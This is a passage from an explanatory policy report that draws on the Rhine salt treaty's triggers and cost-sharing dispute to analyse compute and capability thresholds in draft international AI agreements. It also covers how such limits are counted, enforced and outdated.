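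The refusal upset the Dutch water companies. The North Holland company had just begun to build a softening plant that adds sodium to the water, and had planned it assuming that France would cut the salt. Under pressure from the companies, the government reopened the talks.

### The 1991 protocol

The new plan was to store salt only when the river was too salty. The concentration depends on the amount of chloride and the amount of water:

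concentration in mg/l = 1,000 × load in kg/s ÷ flow in cubic metres per second

A load of 300 kg/s gives a concentration of 150 mg/l when the river flows at 2,000 cubic metres per second, and 250 mg/l when the flow falls to 1,200. Holding back 50 kg/s lowers the concentration by 25 mg/l at the higher flow and by about 42 mg/l at the lower one, so storage helps most when the river is low.

The exact trigger is in an annex to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on the Protection of the Rhine* (1994). France had to start storing salt when two conditions held at once:

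- The chloride concentration at Lobith, the measuring station on the German-Dutch border, had exceeded 200 mg/l for 24 hours without a break.
- A forecasting model showed the flow of the river falling for the next four days.

Storage could stop when the concentration had been at or below 200 mg/l for 24 hours and the model showed the flow rising for four days. A reading of 210 mg/l with rain on the way did not trigger storage, because the river was about to dilute the salt. Once storage had begun, a reading of 190 mg/l was not enough to end it if the flow was still falling. The two rules kept the mines from switching back and forth with every small change, which mattered because they had up to five working days to reach full capacity. At full capacity they would normally hold back 42 to 56 kg/s.

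The protocol set 200 mg/l as a guideline, and its preamble allowed for the river sometimes exceeding it briefly and by a limited amount. Exceeding the guideline created a duty to store salt but did not put France in breach.

The parties capped the cost of storing salt in France at 400 million francs for 1991 to 1998, with a separate limit for each year, and France could stop storing once it reached the limit. It could also stop if a partner failed to pay its annual advance and the available funds ran out. After 1998 it could release the stored salt into the Rhine, as long as the concentration at Lobith stayed within the guideline.

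The four countries also paid for work in the Netherlands, up to 32.37 million guilders. The Dutch would pump brackish water from the Wieringermeer, an area of reclaimed land, into the sea instead of the IJsselmeer, the lake that supplied the North Holland water company. Dieperink estimates that this lowered chloride in the lake by about 30 mg/l. The countries split the cost in the same proportions, so France paid 30 percent. Switzerland received a credit of 12 million francs, half of its share of the French costs, because it had permanently reduced its own salt discharges by closing a soda factory.

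Dieperink calculates that the whole package cost about 500 million francs less than continuous storage. The package also kept much of the Dutch contribution in the Netherlands, which made the payments easier to defend against critics there who disliked giving money to a foreign polluter.

### The dispute over the refund

The negotiators had planned to store about 4.5 million tonnes of salt. Between 1991 and 1998 the mines stored 960,199 tonnes, roughly a fifth of that, because the Rhine carried more water than forecast and chloride concentrations were falling anyway. Switzerland and Germany stopped paying in the mid-1990s when they saw how little salt was being stored. The Netherlands paid its full share, 135.7 million francs, and asked for the unused part back.

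Everyone agreed that France owed a refund. But France put the real cost of storage at roughly 170 francs a tonne, because it had spread fixed costs, such as preparing a watertight site, over far fewer tonnes than it expected. The protocol used a rate of 61.5 francs a tonne, in 1988 prices, to work out each year's spending, and the two governments disagreed about whether this rate also applied to the final accounts.

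Switzerland proposed a compromise in 1999, which Germany accepted and the Netherlands rejected. The Dutch then asked for arbitration, as the convention allowed. Each side's formula appears in the award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004). If Q is the number of tonnes stored and P the number planned, the formulas for the total cost in francs were:

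- **Netherlands:** 40 million + 61.5 × Q
- **France:** 40 million + 29.8 × P + 31.7 × Q

The 40 million francs covered the initial investment, which neither side disputed. France had divided the rate of 61.5 francs into 29.8 francs of fixed costs and 31.7 francs of costs that depended on the tonnage. If the mines had stored exactly what the negotiators planned, the two formulas would have given the same answer. With Q at 0.96 million tonnes and P at 4.55 million, they were far apart:

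| Millions of francs | Dutch method | French method |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 40 | 40 |
| Storing and later removing the salt | 59 | 166 |
| Total in 1988 prices | 99 | 206 |
| Total after France's inflation adjustment | – | 235 |
| Dutch share (34 percent) | 34 | 80 |
| Refund before interest | 102 | 56 |

A simpler example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose two countries plan to store 100 tonnes of salt and split the cost equally. Preparing the site costs 5,000 francs regardless of how much salt arrives, and handling costs 50 francs a tonne. The planned total is 10,000 francs, or 100 francs a tonne, and the downstream country pays its half, 5,000 francs, in advance. Only 20 tonnes arrive, so the upstream country spends 5,000 + 20 × 50 = 6,000 francs.

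At the planned rate, the bill is 20 × 100 = 2,000 francs. The downstream country owes half of that, so it gets back 4,000 of the 5,000 francs it had already paid. Its partner then pays 5,000 of the 6,000 francs actually spent. If they split the actual cost equally instead, the downstream country owes 3,000 francs and gets 2,000 back.

The three arbitrators unanimously chose the fixed rate. The clause on the final accounts referred to the clause containing the 61.5-franc rate, and the arbitrators found nothing in the text to support a separate calculation based on real costs. The negotiating papers also supported the fixed rate. The parties had kept it unchanged when they lowered the planned tonnage from 5.1 million to 4.5 million, so they had treated it as a lump sum. The arbitrators gave no weight to the Dutch argument that polluters should pay, because the protocol departed from that principle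 and general international law did not include it.

They did correct the Dutch arithmetic, which had left inflation out of the costs and had not calculated the interest. They also refused interest on two payments that the Netherlands made in 1998, when it must have known that France was unlikely to use the money. The total was 128.9 million francs, including interest. France had to pay 118.9 million (about €18.1 million) at once and could hold back 10 million for any rise in the cost of removing the salt after 1998.

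Gilbert Guillaume, the arbitrator France had appointed, voted for the award but called the result unreasonable. He estimated the real cost at about 160 million francs in 1988 prices. By that estimate, the Netherlands paid 21 percent instead of 34, and France 57 percent instead of 30. The negotiators had set spending limits to protect France if a dry river forced it to store more salt than it could afford, but they had not considered a wet river. Guillaume thought the two governments should have renegotiated when the forecasts failed, but an arbitrator had no power to rewrite the protocol.

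### How much of the improvement came from the treaty?

The highest chloride concentration that Dutch water companies measured in the Rhine fell from 305 mg/l in 1992 to 246 in 1997, 140 in 2002 and 111 in 2007, but storage under the protocol explains little of this drop. Dieperink calculates that it kept an average of 3.8 kg/s out of the river from 1991 to 1998. That figure overstates the reduction because it counts all the waste, not just the chloride. With the arbitrators' ratio of waste to pure salt, the chloride comes to less than 2 kg/s. Adding the 15 kg/s that the mines had stored since 1987 gives about 17 kg/s, or 5 percent of the peak load of 360 kg/s in 1985.

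An average understates the effect of storage in dry weeks, when the mines could hold back some 50 kg/s. Dieperink credits storage with helping to prevent unacceptably high concentrations, which was the protocol's purpose. But it only postponed some of the pollution, since France could return the salt to the river later.

Dieperink attributes most of the fall in the load to other sources upstream, and suggests that potash mines, coal mines and soda factories may have cut their discharges because of the promise not to increase them. The timing gives this some support, as the load peaked in the year the promise became binding. However, keeping that promise could only stop the load from rising, so something else must have made it fall. Dieperink, citing the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, notes that this was partly because milder winters reduced the amount of salt spread on roads.

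The decline of the mines probably reduced the salt more than anything the parties paid for. The protocol's table lowered the permitted French load by 60 kg/s, from 168 to 108 kg/s, starting in 1999, after a production cut that the mines had scheduled for 1998. The 1976 convention had required the same reduction but never achieved it. The ICPR dates the end of potash mining to around 1998, while Dieperink dates the last mine's closure to 2004. On either date, peak concentrations fell steeply between 1997 and 2002 as the mines wound down. Nobody has separated the effects precisely, but the treaty seems to have done more to limit salt in the worst weeks than to clean up the river.

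### Triggers and prices in an AI agreement

The Rhine trigger combined a measurement with a forecast, and an AI agreement could do the same. Norland and Sudland might require extra safety testing when a developer's training run passes a set number of FLOP and it plans a larger one. Separate conditions for starting and ending the requirement would prevent a developer from escaping it by staying just under the threshold for a month.

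The spending limit is a poor precedent for an AI agreement. France could stop storing salt when the year's money ran out, and the Dutch would then have had salty water for some weeks. If a testing centre ran out of money, developers might release dangerous models without any check, and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. It would be safer to hold back untested models until the two governments find the money.

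Like the salt store's, the centre's costs would be mostly fixed. Suppose it costs $90 million a year to keep open, plus $1 million for each model it tests. If the two governments expect ten models, they might agree on a price of $10 million each. If only two arrive, Norland, as the host, has spent $92 million but can share only $20 million of it with Sudland. A fixed annual charge with a small fee per model would avoid this, provided the agreement also covers what happens when the number of models is far from the forecast.

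The Dutch paid so much because salt flows only downstream. France lost little by polluting, so the Netherlands had to give it a financial reason to stop. This only partly applies to AI. A dangerous model in Norland could harm people in Norland as well as in Sudland, so the country with the most advanced developers has its own reason to pay.

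## What thresholds do the drafted AI agreements contain?

The drafted agreements set limits on AI training runs that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, and most would ban training above the limit. The strictest limit is a tenth of the level at which European law begins to impose special safety duties. Existing laws only require developers to test and report on models that pass a threshold.

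### Thresholds in domestic law

The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the category. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The Commission's guidelines add a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to document them and publish a summary of the training data.

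California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law with the same threshold in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

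American federal thresholds have been short-lived. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners to report any cluster (a group of linked chips) capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. The rule aimed to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

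None of these laws caps the size of a training run, so a developer could train the first section's trillion-parameter model in either Europe or California. At 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would bring its developer under the European duties but not the Californian ones.

### The fullest draft

International proposals generally choose lower numbers than domestic laws, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found when they reviewed them. The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers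 know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other states would join. Its main thresholds are:

- **10^22 FLOP:** Developers may train freely below this level. Above it, they must first submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute. They also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
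- **10^23 FLOP:** Nobody may do more post-training than this. Post-training is further training of a model that has already been through its main training run.
- **10^24 FLOP:** Nobody may carry out a training run larger than this.
- **16 H100-equivalents:** Any larger cluster must be in a registered facility open to inspection.

A technical body could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10^24 FLOP, but the United States or China could veto any exception. The draft also restricts research. MIRI's *Summary* of the text lists methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for a capable general-purpose model, since they would let developers get around a FLOP limit.

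The ban on large training runs applies only to new ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people could download many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using those models but possible to stop large modifications, so the draft limits post-training separately. They compare their ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what states already had. That treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, but the AI draft would let states keep every model they have.

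In the rivalry described in the first section, the ban would affect Chinese developers as well as American ones, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan. But if the best models are American when the agreement begins, they will stay in use, and Beijing could object that the ban keeps China in second place.

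The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and many monitoring details to later annexes. It presents its numbers as best guesses that are expected to need more study.

### Other drafts with numbers

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a shorter treaty in 2023. It also bans AI above 10^24 FLOP, but regulation starts at 10^21 FLOP. Between the two levels, developers must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk estimates, but each government writes its own rules. States must also report large concentrations of chips, but the treaty sets no numeric threshold for "large".

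This treaty is much stricter than the MIRI draft in that it prohibits possessing and using AI systems above the limit as well as developing them, so governments would have to withdraw dozens of models already in use. It also bans human-level AI however little compute it takes. The treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it, so it could come into force without the United States or China and not apply to the largest developers.

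Several later proposals allow much larger training runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four, including the MIRI draft. The other four deal mainly with verification and don't specify a threshold. They report that Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and three co-authors, has the same two figures. Miotti also co-wrote a proposal with a ban at 10^24, a thousand times lower, which suggests that the right number is unsettled. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* also limit processing speed in FLOP per second.

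In the same comparison, the draft by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues has a single threshold, a ban above 10^25 FLOP. MIRI reports that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest requiring companies to have a licence above 10^24. The campaign group PauseAI uses 10^25 but combines it with other tests, such as whether developers expect the model to be more capable than GPT-4. It concedes that this is hard to predict and may be hard to enforce.

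### Drafts that leave the number for later

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" with a compute threshold, but they don't specify a number. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would choose the number, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Developers above the threshold could continue training if they passed audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and an international laboratory would not be exempt.

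This treaty might be easier to sign than one with a ban at 10^24, because no government would have to accept a particular limit in advance. But the institutes would then have to settle the limit themselves, and agree on what risk is unacceptable. When Scholefield and colleagues were writing, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work, so it was unclear who would decide on China's behalf. The trouble over the Colorado agreement's San Luis clause, which had no number, is another reason for caution.

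"Plan A" starts from a pause instead of a ceiling. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* presents it as a recommendation, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out the main steps:

- Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
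- All new training stops for a time, while existing models remain in use.
- After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called "Total Research Transparency". Companies at the frontier must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not the parameters themselves.

The temporary pause works like a training threshold of zero. Inspectors would only have to check that chips were doing inference (running a finished model), without counting FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who also worked on Plan A, suggest that a government could enforce a domestic pause this way, by requiring companies to devote all their compute to inference for outside customers.

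The plan is vaguer about what happens once training resumes. If one country dislikes another's research, the plan is that "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The countries could therefore see a dangerous project clearly and still have no rule that stops it. Under the plan, they would also build more data centres during the agreement, partly for safety research. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement would instead heavily restrict the supply of compute while algorithms continued to improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

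Plan A relies on declarations because about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Consumer chips could change that. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, the plan would limit it through tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

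The table compares the main drafts. A dash means that no figure is given for that item.

| Draft | Needs approval, a licence or safeguards | Prohibited | Chips or processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | States report large concentrations |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
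| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | Above 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Bilge | Joint laboratory only above 10^23 FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Aguirre | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Above a level the institutes choose | Training that the institutes find too risky | – |
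| Plan A | Research open to other countries after the pause | All new training during the pause | Countries declare their compute |

### How to calculate a model's training compute

Suppose a company in Sudland wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training compute is:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This total, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, is 20 percent over the limit in the MIRI draft and in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, but only 12 percent of the European threshold and about 1 percent of the Californian one. The company could get under the two bans by cutting its training data to 1.6 trillion tokens, which would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

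Inspectors can check the result by calculating from the chips' speed. At 40 percent of top speed, a thousand H100s deliver about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so the original run would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If the company declared 1.6 trillion tokens but its chips were busy for the full 35 days, the inspectors would have reason to question the declaration.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure in the MIRI draft, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

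The parties also have to agree which operations to count. Developers can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count every operation at 16 bits or fewer as at least one FLOP, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to 8 bits. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, their definition would exclude most operations in modern training, which use smaller formats.

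Post-training can also decide whether a model passes a threshold. California's law adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on post-training would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and pass the Californian threshold. The MIRI draft applies its limits to each run, and its definition of a run leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. Each run above 10^22 FLOP needs inspectors' approval, so they could refuse a suspicious series of them. Counting smaller runs together would require an explicit rule, like the one Norland and Sudland needed for runs split between data centres.

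### Why an agreement needs a cluster threshold too

A training threshold is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, because a large cluster can finish a banned run quickly. The following table assumes 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days |
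| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The first row uses a speed of 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and a run a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as long.

If two countries agreed only on a training threshold, an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed it in about three days. If they also set a cluster threshold of 16 H100s, a company that stayed within it would need about five years for the same training run. By then its chips would be old, and other developers would probably have found better methods. The company could still pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

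A cluster threshold is not enough by itself either. A registered data centre with 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and registration does not make that run illegal. Inspectors need the training threshold to know what to look for.

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times: 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume 8-bit operations and use of half the chip's top speed, which makes each H100 about two and a half times as productive. Two years is a much smaller margin than five, and a patient government might think the wait worthwhile.

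The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s partly to spare ordinary users. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower threshold would give a wider margin, since eight H100s would need ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors would have to find many more small clusters. The draft allows lowering the threshold to eight if 16 proves too high. Because the threshold is based on computing speed, it takes fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach it, and one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips already exceeds it.

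The cluster threshold is less effective at enforcing the limit on post-training. Sixteen H100s would need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, or about ten weeks under the faster assumptions. A small group could therefore download an existing model and post-train it beyond the legal limit without owning enough chips to have to register.

Several groups could also combine their chips. Ten companies with 15 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 190 days if they could train over the internet without losing speed. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it restricts research into such distributed training. The companies would be breaking the rules, but inspectors would have no registered site where they could detect this.

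The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal affect how soon a developer could reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP. If the limit of 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* applies to the hardware that trains a model, a developer using 40 percent of that speed would need almost eight years. In one year it could reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain it more than the ban. Under Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, the same developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

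Negotiators who change one number will therefore often have to change the other. Suppose Norland and Sudland start with the MIRI figures and later cut the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. To keep the five-year margin, they would have to lower the cluster threshold from 16 H100s to 1.6. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the new threshold would equal roughly 5 to 16 home computers. The two governments would then have to register small offices and some hobbyists as well as data centres.

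## How should a threshold be set and changed when the tipping point is unknown?

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so negotiators cannot set an AI threshold at the tipping point. They can instead choose a quantity they can count, set the limit low enough to leave a margin for error, and agree beforehand on a quick way to change it. Revision matters more for AI than it did for salt in the Colorado or the Rhine, because a gram of salt does the same harm every year, while researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP.

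### The case for counting compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs are hard to hide, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and FLOP are countable.

Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before they train a model, so they are unlikely to cross a FLOP limit by accident. MIRI, which wrote the strictest draft, says in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would ideally limit dangerous abilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain.

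MIRI concedes that compute is only loosely linked to danger. A model trained with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute. Companies forecast the results of large training runs with "scaling laws", formulas that relate training compute to how accurately a model predicts text. That accuracy does not show whether the model can do AI research or help build a weapon, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

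### How quickly a FLOP limit goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed limit of L FLOP will allow in t years what L × r^t FLOP would allow today. If r is 3, the limit loosens tenfold in log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce what takes 10^25 FLOP today.

The latest survey of the rate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), draws on several estimates close to 3: about 2.5 for image recognition, 2.7 for the main training run of language models, and 3.2 for running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Other methods give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes post-training and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent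 chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 does today | What 10^24 FLOP equals after three years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^27 |
| 20 times | 9 months | 8 × 10^27 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given benchmark score, and gets 16× or 60× per year depending on how it averages the results. Its author expects about 20× for the coming year. A commenter objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models need less training compute because they compute for longer when they answer. The author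 accepted the first point as an important limitation, but replied that teaching models to reason might count as algorithmic progress. Even so, the catch-up rate matters most for a ban, because a ban has to stop everyone from reaching a dangerous ability with less compute. A factor of 3 is therefore a reasonable minimum for planning, and negotiators should check whether their agreement would still work at a factor of 10.

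A cap might hold better than the table suggests if new algorithms help mainly in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs at different scales. At a very small scale, all the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8, while an earlier study had estimated a factor of 22,000 over a decade. Most of the gain at large scale came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size with its training data.

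*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which abilities stop improving once training compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It adds that researchers confined to small runs might learn to make better use of them. Epoch AI also notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so conclusions about runs of 10^23 require a very long extrapolation, and that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale probably explains part of the measured progress, but negotiators cannot count on a compute cap to stop the rest.

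Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They calculate that the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would also shrink by a factor of 3 each year, so their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training.

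Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI draft, expects in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett admits that such limits are hard to verify, since a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI did the research itself, as it has begun to do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

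A threshold that triggers duties, by contrast, can become too low over time. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more and more models pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. Regulators may want to raise a threshold for testing to concentrate on the most advanced models, even while the threshold for a ban on dangerous training needs to be lowered.

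### Ways around a training limit

Developers can improve a finished model with further training, and little is known about how much ability each extra FLOP adds at that stage. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate the trend. A separate limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, is therefore even more of a guess than the main limit.

They can also use more compute when the model runs. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their answers without adding to the training total. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of this extra computation might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so if a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters too.

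A third method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the abilities of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a ban at 10^24. DistilBERT is a small, early language model, so the ratio may differ for modern ones.

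Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it mainly spreads abilities that already exist. That limits the danger if the parties stop before anyone trains a catastrophic model. But the MIRI draft leaves today's best models in use, and developers could distill them into smaller ones for years. The draft's list of approved techniques might not prevent this, because MIRI envisages allowing methods known before the agreement.

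### The reasons for a limit of 10^24

MIRI compares developing AI to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard. It calls its limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement begins. Today's strongest models were trained with far more compute, and MIRI does not consider them dangerous enough to need a ban. But it thinks they may be close to automating AI research, and that existing tests are too unreliable to show how close.

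The limit of 10^24 FLOP also allows for delay, since MIRI imagines that the agreement would take effect in one to two years. If training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, a run of that size would then be equivalent to one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, roughly the compute of DeepSeek-V3 or somewhat more. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, because inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. It set the lower threshold, above which developers need approval, at 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake.

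The main drawback of a low limit is that it would prevent useful AI from being built. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, and a government that doubts the tipping point exists has little reason to accept that loss. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. If so, the tipping point may be further away than MIRI fears, and a higher limit might be safe for now.

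Naam's evidence concerns what models do today, so it doesn't show where the tipping point is either. The better argument for starting low is that governments can raise a limit later but cannot recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. That supports a cautious limit, but not 10^24 in particular. A government that wanted only to slow development could reasonably choose a higher number.

### Thresholds on tested abilities

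A threshold on abilities would avoid the problem of improving algorithms, because it would apply to a model that can do something dangerous whether its training took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Norland and Sudland, the imaginary countries in the earlier examples, might forbid the release of any model with a horizon above 40 hours.

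Reliable measurements are difficult to get. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described an estimate for one model with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. That range would have been too wide to determine whether the model complied with a 40-hour limit.

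Testers would also have to keep ahead of the models. If the best models had a horizon of 20 hours and horizons doubled every four months, they would reach a 40-hour limit in four months. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

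A precise score might still be a poor measure of danger. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores all of them and none involves working with or against other agents. Horizons are also much shorter if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that a test can rank models but not measure how much better one is than another. A small rise in the score could hide a large rise in real ability. Negotiators therefore couldn't assume that a limit of 40 hours leaves twice the safety margin of a limit of 80.

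Developers who want to stay under a limit on abilities would gain from a weak test. They know their models best, and they could avoid showing the testers how to get the best results. Limits on compute and abilities work better together. A FLOP count known in advance can be used to decide which runs need approval and testing, and tests repeated during training can be grounds for stopping a run that is still below the FLOP limit. If a test finds no dangerous ability, the developer should still have to obey the FLOP limit, because the test may be too weak.

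### Thresholds on spending and chips

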